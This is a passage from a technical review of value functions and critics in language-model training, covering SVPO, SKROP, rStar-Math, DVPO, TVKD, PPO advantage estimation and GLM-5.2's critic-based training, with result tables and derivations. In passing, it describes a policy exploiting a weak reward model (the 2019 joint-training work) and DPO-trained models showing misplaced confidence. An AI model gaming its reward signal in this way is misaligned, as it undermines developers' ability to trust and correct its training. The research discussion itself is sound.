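Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek mathematics model that writes and runs Python code, using 15,000 training questions from GSM8K and MATH. They also tested it on Chinese and American exam problems (GaoKao2023) and undergraduate science problems (OCWCourses), which were not used in training. In the search rows, the model keeps one or three partial solutions, generates five extensions of each, and uses the value head to choose among them.

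| Method | GSM8K | MATH | GaoKao2023 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 77.7% | 56.9% | 43.1% | 27.5% |
| DPO on whole solutions | 78.9% | 57.1% | 45.4% | 28.3% |
| SVPO without tying term | 80.2% | 58.3% | 46.2% | 32.1% |
| SVPO | 81.7% | 59.5% | 47.1% | 34.2% |
| SVPO, search keeping one | 85.9% | 64.4% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| SVPO, search keeping three | 86.5% | 67.2% | 55.3% | 40.8% |
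| Same search, trained without regression | 82.1% | 56.7% | 45.7% | 28.6% |

Using the value head in search added 4.9 points on MATH when the search kept one partial solution and 7.7 when it kept three. Search gave similar gains on Llama 3 8B, raising its MATH accuracy from 48.8% to 56.3%. AlphaMath, an earlier tree-search method from the same group, scored an average of 5.3 points lower than SVPO when the search kept one solution and 3.7 points lower when it kept three.

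It is harder to tell whether the value loss also improves the policy. SVPO without search beats DPO trained on whole solutions by 1.7 to 5.9 points, but it uses different pairs as well as a different loss. No run used step-level DPO without a value head, which would have separated the two effects. Removing the tying term lowered scores by 0.9 to 2.1 points, which is surprising for a term with so little weight. Each setting has a single reported figure, and on OCWCourses, which has 272 problems, 2.1 points is about six problems. Part of this effect could be variation between training runs.

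The last row shows the strongest ablation result. On three of the four tests, a search that kept three partial solutions without regression did worse than the full method's policy did with no search. It also did considerably worse than a search that kept only one. Chen and colleagues explain that a search with several partial solutions has to compare cousins, and that preferences alone give too little information to do so. Their pairs do include some cousins, but those negatives never led to a right answer, so they give little information about how to order two prefixes that both sometimes succeed. Removing the margin loss and keeping regression also lowered accuracy, so the two losses seem to complement each other.

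Accuracy on MATH fell when the margin $\gamma$ was zero and when it was too large. Too large a margin makes the hinge loss push scores towards −1 and 1, which makes good candidates hard to tell apart. Results changed little with $\beta$.

Chen and colleagues also compared the policy's ranking, given by $\Delta_\pi$, with the value head's, given by $\Delta_V$. They built 10,633 new pairs from 400 test questions. The policy's ranking was among the most accurate on training pairs but did poorly on the new ones. The value head did much better on the new pairs, even when it was trained with the margin loss alone. The policy had therefore overfitted the training preferences far more than the value head, although the two share almost all their weights.

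### A variant for legal exams

*Towards Stepwise Domain Knowledge-Driven Reasoning Optimization and Reflection Improvement* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to Chinese legal exam questions with four options. Its method, SKROP, lets the model look up legal texts as it reasons. Each solution starts with a randomly drawn guess at the answer, so that the search branches differ. The Q-values in each training pair must differ by at least 0.1, and search and training alternate for up to four rounds.

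SKROP drops the ranking loss on values. It keeps DPO, imitation and the tying term, with the same weights as SVPO, and fits the value head by regression with a tolerance:

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \tfrac12\sum_{i\in\{w,l\}} \max\big(0,\,(V(s_i)-Q_i)^2-\gamma\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is 0.1, so the loss ignores errors of up to about 0.32. It allows this margin because a short search gives only rough Q-values, which the head should not fit exactly. If the search values of A and B are 0.6 and −0.4, the head can predict 0.29 and −0.09 without penalty and still rank A above B. But if two steps succeed 60% and 50% of the time, their values are 0.2 and 0, and the head can rank them in either order without penalty.

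A margin loss would correct that, and Liu and colleagues tested this by adding SVPO's margin loss to their method. Average accuracy over four sets of exam questions rose from 64.80% to 64.87% with a Qwen model and fell from 45.79% to 45.57% with a Llama model. With 1,632 questions, both changes are far too small to distinguish from chance, especially since the team reports the best of several rounds. But accuracy here measures only final answers, so it might not reflect an improvement in how the value head ranks steps.

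The other ablations, all on Qwen, concern the policy and its data. Accuracy fell to 61.4% without imitation, 62.6% without sibling pairs, 63.0% without random guesses and 63.2% without cousin pairs. Liu and colleagues never removed the value loss or the tying term, so their results do not show whether the value head helps the policy. A further stage, which trains the model to prefer text that identifies and corrects its own mistakes, raised the averages to 65.8% and 46.8%.

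The large effect of imitation fits a result in *From r to Q*. Rafailov and colleagues show that, at any prefix,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right] = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two policies are and is never negative. Continuations typical of the reference model must therefore lose log-probability on average as the policy moves away from it. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers, in which case the preferred answers lose probability too. Imitation counteracts this directly.

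### What sharing parameters costs

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports several failed attempts to combine a reward model and a policy in one network. Joint training was meant to keep the reward model strong enough that the policy could not exploit it. But the reward model had at most 60,000 training examples and the policy had 2 million episodes, so the reward model needed many passes over its data to keep pace, and it overfitted. SVPO avoids this imbalance because both outputs learn from the same pairs.

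Even with balanced data, the two losses can pull the shared weights in different directions. Let $g_\pi$ and $g_V$ be their gradients, $\lambda$ the weight on the value loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. One small update changes the policy loss by about

$$-\eta\big(\|g_\pi\|^2 + \lambda\, g_\pi\cdot g_V\big)$$

If the gradients point in similar directions, the value loss helps the policy. If they oppose each other, it slows the policy's improvement, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the policy worse. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues varied the loss weights or reported the angle between the gradients, which a developer could compute from any batch. SKROP uses SVPO's weights unchanged, although its task is different and it lacks the margin loss that was present when those weights were set.

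A shared value head may also repeat the policy's mistakes. Suppose the network's representation of step B does not encode that some numbers are on both lists. The policy then continues to 53, and the value head, which uses the same representation, lacks the information needed to detect the error. Training on checked final answers can correct this on the training questions, but on new questions the policy and the value head may well both be wrong. The tying term could make this worse, since it trains the policy to match the value head, including its errors.

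SVPO's test on new pairs provides the only evidence about this risk. The value head correctly ranked many pairs that the policy's implicit reward got wrong, so it does not simply reproduce the policy's rankings. Chen and colleagues did not train a separate value network of the same size, so it is unknown whether one would have detected more of the policy's errors.

### Is the value loss redundant?

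There is a serious objection to the whole design, which is that DPO already learns a value function. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive what each token's log-ratio means if DPO finds the best policy for its implicit reward:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s+a) - V^*(s)$$

When the only reward comes at the end, summing these terms over an unfinished answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves the value of the unfinished answer minus the value of the prompt. The policy's probabilities would then rank any two partial answers to the same prompt, even of different lengths, without a value head. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) argues similarly that DPO yields an optimal estimate of each token's reward, assuming that an answer's reward is a linear combination of its tokens' rewards.

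Rafailov and colleagues offer some evidence that this works in practice. In a summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry-level to management. The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model dropped at the two errors and stayed about the same elsewhere. They also had the model keep the five most probable partial summaries as it wrote, which by their derivation is equivalent to a search guided by the optimal value function. This raised its win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10% to 15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse.

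One reply is that developers usually want a different value from $V^*$. $V^*$ is $V_\lambda$ from the previous section with $\lambda = \beta$, which describes the best policy under a penalty for leaving the reference model. If the reference model succeeds 80% of the time from A and 30% from B, a right answer has reward 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, then $V^*$ is 0.98 at A and 0.88 at B. The order is right, but the difference of 0.1 understates how much worse B is for the model that will actually finish the text. A value head trained by regression on rollouts would learn 0.8 and 0.3.

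The derivation also assumes a perfect fit, which a trained network only approximates. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, left open how well its implicit reward would generalise to unfamiliar data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that the implicit reward fits the training data about as well as an explicit reward model but generalises less well, especially when the test data differ from the training data.

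Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain the reason convincingly in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They compared implicit and explicit reward models trained with the same base models, data and logistic loss. In their simplest experiment, the preferred answer agrees with a statement and the dispreferred one disagrees, with four wordings of each. Both kinds of model ranked these wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time, while the implicit models were right 2% of the time, far below chance.

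For example, suppose a model answers "Yes" or "Sure" with probability 40% each and "No" with 20%, and a training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". One update raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "No" by 0.1. The logit of "Sure" does not change, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so its probability falls to 39%. Its implicit reward also falls, even though "Sure" means the same as "Yes".

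An explicit head behaves differently. If only the head's weights change, its score for a new text $\bar y$ moves by

$$\eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{w} - h_{l}\big\rangle$$

where the $h$ are the network's representations of the three texts and $g$ is a positive number. "Sure" gains if its representation is closer to that of "Yes" than to that of "No", whatever tokens it contains. The analysis assumes fixed representations, but the experiments trained all the weights and showed the same pattern.

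Razin and colleagues also rule out a more familiar explanation, that an implicit model is worse at judging answers because it must also learn to generate good ones. They trained implicit and explicit models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start, because such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models judged 99.3% of new routes correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models, even though they generated no correct routes.

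Explicit scores are not always better, however. With six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on general chat data, explicit scores did better on paraphrased and translated answers, but implicit scores did as well or better on mathematics and code. All these tests used complete answers and explicit models that were not also being trained as policies, so an SVPO value head might be less robust.

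The objection is still reasonable for a developer who only wants a better policy. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies DPO to the best and worst candidates for each step, with no value term, and SVPO's experiments do not show that adding one would help. For search, the evidence favours a value head, because SVPO's value head ranked new steps better than the policy's implicit reward did. But Chen and colleagues did not run the same search guided by the implicit reward, which would have been the most direct test of the objection.

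### A value signal without a value loss

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a value signal in Qwen3-8B, which has no value head. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. They then compared the model's activations before and after the word or symbol that meets the criterion, using the next paragraph the assistant writes after discovering it. The average difference gives a direction, called the value axis. A text's internal value is how closely its activations point in that direction.

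More generally, the axis seems to track whether the model is on course. On competition math, internal value was higher when the model was confident in its answer and dropped just before it changed its approach. Adding the direction to the activations made the model change its approach less often, and subtracting it made the model do so more often.

Jiang and colleagues then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick one particular word from a list. The copies chose their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. Although the loss had no value term, the preferred word had the highest internal value in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%, and this share rose in 44 of the 50 copies. In ordinary sentences, the internal value of preferred words rose about 25 times as much as that of control words. Ten copies trained to avoid a word changed less. The avoided word ranked lowest in 27.3% of trials,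 up from 21.9%.

This supports the idea that DPO teaches a model something like a value, but the signal is weak. The model nearly always chose the preferred word, yet in almost two thirds of trials some other word still had the highest internal value. The signal also depended on who used the word. In ten of the copies, the share of trials in which the preferred word had the highest value rose from 24.1% to 35.9% when the word was in the assistant's reply, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when it was in the user's message. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis measures the model's confidence in its own course of action rather than how desirable it finds a word.

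That confidence can be misplaced. When Jiang and colleagues asked 20 of the copies to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the copies wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, much as the original model did when the team artificially raised its internal value. Control words had little effect, and copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it. Using a word like "keyboard" has no bearing on whether a program is correct. A value head on the same network could also learn this false confidence unless its training includes checked outcomes that contradict it.

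The word experiments cover only one 8-billion-parameter model, and a different way of constructing the axis might give different results. Jiang and colleagues also did not test whether DPO on reasoning steps makes the axis better at predicting which unfinished solutions will succeed. The axis would have to make such predictions to replace a trained value head.

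## Training the policy with a separately trained value function

A developer can also train the value function first, as a separate network, and then use it to improve the policy. Its scores can determine which solutions the policy imitates, supply the advantages for reinforcement learning, or add a term to a preference loss such as DPO. Selecting solutions mainly requires ranking them correctly, so a ranking loss works well for this. Reinforcement learning needs more than a correct ranking because it often combines scores from different prefixes with actual rewards.

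### Selecting solutions to imitate

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter policy to imitate the best solutions that a tree search finds to mathematics problems. A second network, the process preference model, scores unfinished solutions. It starts as a copy of the policy with a value head in place of the output layer.

At each point in the search, the policy proposes several next steps, each consisting of an explanation and Python code. The search discards any step whose code fails to run and follows the remaining step with the largest

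$$\frac{q(s)}{N(s)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}(s)}{N(s)}}$$

where $N$ counts visits and $q$ is a running total that gains 1 for every right final answer reached through the step and loses 1 for every wrong one. The first term is the step's Q-value, and the second encourages exploration, as in SVPO's search. In the later rounds of training, $q$ starts at the preference model's score instead of zero, so the score carries about as much weight as one finished solution.

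To train the preference model, Guan and colleagues take the two candidates with the highest Q-values at each step and the two with the lowest. The preferred candidates must lead to a right answer and the dispreferred ones to a wrong answer. Pairing each good candidate with each bad one gives four pairs, which all share the preceding steps. At the final step, they instead compare two correct complete solutions with two wrong ones, because the same preceding steps rarely lead to different answers. Problems that the search always or never solves give no pairs.

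The preference model learns from these pairs with the logistic loss, and a tanh function keeps its scores between −1 and 1. The two scores in a pair can therefore differ by at most 2, the gap that minimizes the expected loss when the pair's label is right 88% of the time. Training on more reliable pairs pushes the two scores towards opposite ends of the range. This fits the team's reason for using pairs. They consider Q-values estimated from even many rollouts accurate enough to separate good steps from bad ones, but too imprecise to grade the steps within each group.

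Guan and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy to imitate the two correct solutions with the highest average Q-values for each problem. They ran four rounds of search and training on 747,000 problems. The last column of the table shows the accuracy when the preference model guides a search for eight solutions and picks the best one.

| Round | Models that ran the search | Training problems solved | Policy alone, MATH | Policy with search, MATH |
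|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 236B DeepSeek model | 60% | 69.6% | 75.2% |
| 2 | Policy from round 1 | 67% | 73.6% | 86.6% |
| 3 | Policy and preference model from round 2 | 78% | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| 4 | Policy and preference model from round 3 | 90% | 78.4% | 89.4% |

The base model scored 58.8% on MATH. In the first round, the policy imitates solutions from a much larger model that scored 75.3%, although Guan and colleagues describe their method as free of distillation from superior models. The policy alone did not pass that score until round 3. Some of the increase in solved training problems also comes from extra compute, because in round 4 the team ran up to 128 rollouts on problems that 16 rollouts had not solved.

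The preference model influenced the training solutions only in rounds 3 and 4. During those rounds, the policy's own accuracy on MATH rose by 4.8 points, and its score on the AIME, a difficult American competition, rose from 3 to 8 of the 30 problems. In a separate, more direct test, the team fine-tuned the base model on two correct solutions per problem and varied the source of the solutions. Accuracy on MATH was 72.4% with random samples from the round-3 policy, 73.4% with solutions that an outcome reward model had selected from 32 samples, and 78.4% with solutions from the guided search. Guided search therefore seems to produce better examples than plain sampling, although it may also solve harder problems and so change which problems the policy learns from.

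Most of the improvement still depends on having the preference model at test time. The paper's main result, a rise from 58.8% to 90.0%, uses a search over 64 solutions, whereas the trained policy scores 78.4% alone. With the round-1 policy, replacing the round-1 preference model with the round-4 one raised accuracy with search from 75.2% to 87.0%. Upgrading the policy as well added only 2.4 points.

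Guan and colleagues also compared the preference model with two alternatives trained on data from the same round. One is an outcome model, trained on pairs to score finished solutions. The other, which they call PQM, fits the Q-values of steps by squared error. It is unrelated to Li and Li's ranking method of the same name.

| Test set | Outcome model, no tree search | Regression on Q-values, with search | Preference model, with search |
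|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 82.6% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 65.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 55.1% | 62.9% | 65.3% |
| College Math | 55.5% | 57.6% | 59.0% |
| GSM8K | 92.3% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Gaokao 2023 | 72.5% | 79.5% | 80.5% |

The outcome model scores lower partly because it was run without search. The last two columns are a fairer comparison, and in them ranking leads on all seven test sets. The differences are small, with one problem on AIME, one on AMC and six on MATH. The consistent lead is more persuasive than any single result, but all seven results come from the same two reward models, so one unusually good or bad training run could affect every row.

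### Selecting actions at run time

A value function can also choose among candidates while the policy is in use, which improves the results without changing the policy's weights. In *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied this for agents that answer questions by searching for documents. At each step, the policy, or actor, proposes several actions, each a search query or a final answer. The value function, or critic, scores them, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one.

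Xiong and colleagues trained the actor on 1,000 questions from either HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, or MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They tried imitation, DPO on preferred and dispreferred actions, and reinforcement learning with a process reward model trained on preferences. Imitation was enough for agents that answer in a single step, but agents that search repeatedly gained more from the other two methods. With the team's own agent design, DPO worked best and raised F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by an average of 3.92%. The team suggests that the agent benefits from examples of what to avoid because unproductive search actions far outnumber productive ones.

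Adding the critic improved all the multi-step agents on both general and medical questions. Single-step agents that reasoned or retrieved documents before answering improved on general questions but did worse on MedQA, and a single-step agent that answered directly did not improve.

The critic also worked with a policy it was not trained on. Trained on searches by Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the MedQA accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a proprietary model whose weights the team could not change, from 76.8% to 78.1%. The gain is small, but one would expect it because the critic only has to choose between queries. Two models can mostly agree on which of two queries is better even if their success rates after the same query are very different.

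### PPO and generalized advantage estimation

Reinforcement learning changes the policy according to how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. Its most common algorithm with a critic is proximal policy optimization (PPO). In the standard form, described by Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, PPO maximises the average over all steps of

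$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\hat A_t$ estimates the advantage of the step $a_t$, and $\rho_t$ is the step's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the text. The clip function keeps its first argument between the other two. Suppose step A had a probability of 50% and an advantage of +0.25, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Raising A's probability to 60% improves the objective, but raising it further has no benefit. This stops a single batch of text from changing the policy too much.

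PPO usually takes its advantages from generalized advantage estimation (GAE). With one reward at the end and no discounting, the method first computes the temporal-difference residual, which is the change in predicted value at each step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} \lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero until the last step, and a finished text has a value of zero because no reward remains. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later residuals get.

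With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is a single residual, which for step A in the counting problem is 0.8 − 0.55 = 0.25. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel and leave the final reward minus the value of the prefix. This is +0.45 when the completion from A is right and −0.55 when it is wrong. The average over many completions is again 0.25, but individual estimates vary a lot. A smaller $\lambda$ therefore reduces noise but relies more on the critic's accuracy.

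### The effect of an unknown offset

Pairs with a shared prefix leave one offset per prefix undetermined, as the section on the ranking loss explained. Suppose a ranking-trained critic is otherwise perfect, so that its score for the next prefix is

$$\tilde V(s_{t+1}) = V(s_{t+1}) + c(s_t)$$

where $c(s_t)$ is the same for every continuation of $s_t$. Let $n$ be the number of scored prefixes between the current step and the finished text. Putting these scores into GAE adds the following error to the advantage:

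$$-c(s_{t-1}) + (1-\lambda)\Big[c(s_t) + \lambda\, c(s_{t+1}) + \dots + \lambda^{n-1} c(s_{t+n-1})\Big]$$

An error that depends only on the current prefix is harmless on average. In the plain policy gradient, each step's advantage multiplies the gradient of its log-probability. If every advantage at $s$ contains the same extra amount $b(s)$, the extra update averages to

$$b(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = 0$$

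because the probabilities always add up to 1. Such an amount is called a baseline.

At $\lambda = 1$, the bracket disappears and the error is just $-c(s_{t-1})$, which was fixed before the policy chose the step. At $\lambda = 0$, the error is $c(s_t) - c(s_{t-1})$, which was also fixed before that choice. For any $\lambda$ in between, the error includes $c(s_{t+1})$, the offset of the prefix that the chosen step creates. This offset can differ between A and B, so it can change which one the policy learns to prefer.

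Suppose the offset is −5 for continuations of A and 0 for continuations of B, and there is one more scored prefix before the final answer. With $\lambda = 0.5$, A's advantage shifts by 0.5 × 0.5 × (−5) = −1.25. A is actually better than B by 0.5, so it now appears worse by 0.75. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the shift is only −0.24 and A still ranks above B. But if 20 scored prefixes follow and all the ones after A have an offset of −5, the shift is −2.96. A $\lambda$ close to 1 therefore limits the shift much better in short texts than in long ones.

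Even a constant offset causes a problem if texts vary in length. If every score is too high by $k$, the error is $-k\lambda^{n}$, which shrinks as the remaining text gets longer. A positive offset therefore rewards the policy for writing more. At $\lambda = 0$, this affects only the choice between finishing now and continuing, because PPO uses the actual reward for a finished text but the critic's offset score for an unfinished one. The offset is a true baseline at $\lambda = 0$ only if all possible steps continue the text or the critic also scores finished texts.

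An offset that cancels on average can still make individual updates noisier. An offset of 5, for example, would turn the advantages of A and B from +0.25 and −0.25 into 5.25 and 4.75. Every update would then make the sampled step more probable, and the correct direction would emerge only over many samples. The offset cancels exactly only for the plain policy gradient, because PPO's clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently.

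The two safe settings involve a trade-off. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic cannot change the average update. It can only reduce noise, and it needs correct offsets to do that well. At $\lambda = 0$, the critic's ordering determines the update at every step except the last, so a ranking-trained critic is most useful here, but mistakes in its ordering also do the most damage.

### Arbitrary scales

Fixing the offset would not fix the scale. With ten rollouts per label, the ideal value gap between A and B under the logistic loss is 5.59, while their success rates differ by 0.5. At $\lambda = 0$, scaling all gaps by a common factor acts like a larger learning rate. But PPO usually also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, and then the scale changes which policy is best. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the best policy favours A over B, relative to the reference model, by a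 factor of about 2.7 if the value gap is 0.5 and about 70,000 if it is 5.59.

A single scaling factor cannot always correct the scores. The hinge loss pushes every pair toward the same gap, so the policy would learn as strongly from a minor mistake as from a serious one. The units also don't match at the last step, where the advantage subtracts a score in arbitrary units from a reward of 0 or 1. Fitting a curve that maps scores to observed success rates could reduce these problems, but it requires numerical outcomes from rollouts, as adding a regression loss would.

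### DVPO: a frozen critic trained by regression

Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO) avoids an arbitrary scale by turning preferences into numbers before training. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to replace the usual sequence of training a reward model on preferences and then training a critic alongside the policy. DVPO trains a value model directly on the preference data, freezes it, and uses it as the critic.

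The main version uses the numerical quality scores in UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from many models. A variant needs only pairs, and gives the preferred answer a return of +1 and the dispreferred one −1. The value model then learns by temporal-difference regression, which minimises

$$\big(r_t + \gamma\, Q(\tau, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q(\tau, s_t, a_t)\big)^2$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The extra input $\tau$ is a sample of the policy's answers to other questions. It shows the value model what kind of writer will finish the text, so that one network can estimate values for different policies. Huang and colleagues report that the two kinds of labels gave comparable performance.

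Labels of +1 and −1 are on a fixed scale, but they no longer record which answer each one was compared with. In the example from Rashid and colleagues, prefix P wins one of its three comparisons with prefix Q, so the average return is −1/3 for P and +1/3 for Q. Regression therefore ranks Q above P, as the logistic loss on truncated answers did.

During policy training, DVPO uses the frozen Q-value as the advantage, without subtracting the value of the prefix. The Q-values need to be correct only up to a baseline, and comparisons between siblings can determine them to that extent. A value function trained by ranking could therefore replace DVPO's critic without an offset problem, although its scale would still be arbitrary.

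DVPO matched or exceeded established methods on three benchmarks of chat quality (MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard), using models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It used 30% to 40% less GPU memory and 30% to 45% less training time than these methods. Standard PPO has to hold four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic.

Huang and colleagues argue that training a critic during policy learning is redundant, because the reward model is already fixed and no new human feedback arrives. They are right about the reward, but they overlook the policy's new completions, which show how often the changed policy recovers from a step like B. An ordinary critic can learn from these completions that B's value has risen from 0.3 to 0.9, while a frozen one cannot. The sample $\tau$ may help the frozen critic if its training data included policies that behave like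 the new one.

The equivalence theorem shows that the two approaches give nearly the same policy updates if both value functions are close to the true Q-values of the current policy. Because it assumes this closeness, it can't show that a frozen critic stays accurate as the policy changes. The benchmark results are better evidence that staleness did little harm in these tests, but this may not hold for tasks in which an agent acts hundreds of times, since chat answers are short by comparison.

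### TVKD: adding values to a preference loss

Values can also enter training as an additional reward. If the addition at each step is the change in some function $\Phi$ of the prefix, it does not affect which policy is best. This technique is called potential-based reward shaping, and $\Phi$ is the potential. Over a whole text, the additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

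If every finished text has the same potential, the changes in potential add up to the same total for every answer to a prompt. Suppose the potential is the success rate in the counting problem, finished texts have potential zero, and each solution has one step left after A or B. Taking A adds 0.25 and finishing adds −0.8. Taking B adds −0.25 and finishing adds −0.3. Both totals are −0.55, so the policy gets an early signal that A is better, but choosing A doesn't raise the total.

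The guarantee holds for any potential, including a ranking-trained value function with arbitrary offsets and an arbitrary scale. A poor potential can slow learning, but it cannot change the goal. The guarantee assumes that training uses the sum of the rewards until the end of the text. If training used only the immediate reward, the later additions would not cancel the earlier ones.

Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to DPO in a method called Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD). A large DPO-trained teacher helps a smaller student learn from a fixed set of preference pairs. The potential comes from the teacher's logits $Q_\phi$, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as Q-values:

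$$V_\phi(s) = \beta\log\sum_a e^{Q_\phi(s,a)/\beta}$$

Subtracting the shaping terms from the student's log-probabilities and adding them up over each answer gives the loss $-\log\sigma(M)$ with

$$M = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)} - \alpha\big[V_\phi(x+y_w) - V_\phi(x+y_l)\big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the teacher's influence. All the intermediate values have cancelled, and so has the value of the prompt. Only the teacher's values for the two finished answers remain.

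The theoretical guarantee requires all finished answers to have the same potential, but in that case the bracket is zero and the teacher has no effect on the loss. Any effect of TVKD must therefore come from differences in potential that the guarantee rules out. If the teacher values the preferred answer 2 higher than the dispreferred one, for example, the student's own gap must be $2\alpha$ larger to reach the same loss. The teacher's values act as a margin that varies from pair to pair, and they change the best policy.

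Such a margin could still be useful, because a preference label records which answer is better but not by how much. However, the values are less reliable than they appear, because DPO does not determine the overall level of the logits. DPO depends only on token probabilities, and adding 3 to every logit at a prefix leaves those unchanged but raises $V_\phi$ by 3. The teacher's values therefore also have an arbitrary offset, like those of a ranking-trained critic.

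Kwon and colleagues report consistent improvements for students with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on several benchmarks, including MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Neither model has to generate new text because the teacher only scores answers already in the dataset. The improvements suggest that the teacher's values contain useful information, but the shaping theorem does not explain why.

### The return of learned critics for long tasks

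Many recent language models were trained with reinforcement learning without a critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. This works well for short problems but is awkward for agents that write code and use tools for hours, because training has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group.

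In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and presented it in its announcement, *GLM-5.2* (2026), as a model for such long tasks. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI news report, Z.ai trained earlier GLM models with GRPO. The attempts for GLM-5.2 were so long that the team split them into pieces. This made averaging difficult, so the team switched to PPO with a critic.

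Hou and colleagues, two of whom were interns at Z.ai, say that the company used their method, Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), to train GLM-5.2. SAO generates one attempt per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is complete. Without a group average, the method depends heavily on its critic, so Hou and colleagues pretrain the critic on more data and update it twice for every policy update. They also freeze the critic's attention layers, which were the main source of instability, and skip text from outside tools when calculating advantages.

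They give squared error between the predicted value and the final reward as PPO's standard critic loss, and none of their changes replaces it with a ranking loss, so GLM-5.2's critic almost certainly learned by regression. The offset derivation shows why regression is sensible here. SAO sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(1.5\,l)$ for a response of $l$ tokens, which is 0.99993 at 10,000 tokens. Even with $\lambda$ this close to 1, the later offsets have a combined weight of about 0.49 in the first token's advantage. If those offsets were all −5, the advantage would be off by about 2.4, which is more than the range of a reward between 0 and 1.

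On a 30-billion-parameter model, SAO scored about 4 points higher than GRPO on each of four mathematics benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO scored 27.0%. Both methods used the same improved clipping. Replacing the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt gave considerably worse results, so the critic appears to help.

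*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes another part of GLM-5.2's training, in which the agent summarises its history when its context fills up and continues from the summary. Attempts at the same task then continue from different summaries, which a group average does not account for. A critic can estimate the value of each summary separately. The method raised a GLM model's score on a sample of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks by 6.6 points, to 66.4%, but this gain is measured against the base model before this training, so it provides little evidence of how much the critic contributed.

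Other developers have adopted the approach. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists SAO among the techniques behind GLM-5.2 and its successor GLM-5.3. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports that the developers of Occamy, a 35-billion-parameter model for office work, followed both papers. Their critic started from the policy's weights and trained alone for 20 steps before policy training began.

The benefit may be limited to long tasks. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduces a version of SAO without pretraining the critic, and finds that the critic helps assign credit over long sequences of tool use once its predictions are accurate. For reasoning without tools, the critic adds little to a single baseline for the whole answer. The paper proposes starting with group comparisons and switching to single attempts once the critic is accurate enough. A critic may not be essential even for long tasks, since *FlashREINFORCE*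 (2026) reports stable training of large models from one attempt per prompt without one.

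## Ranking compared with regression

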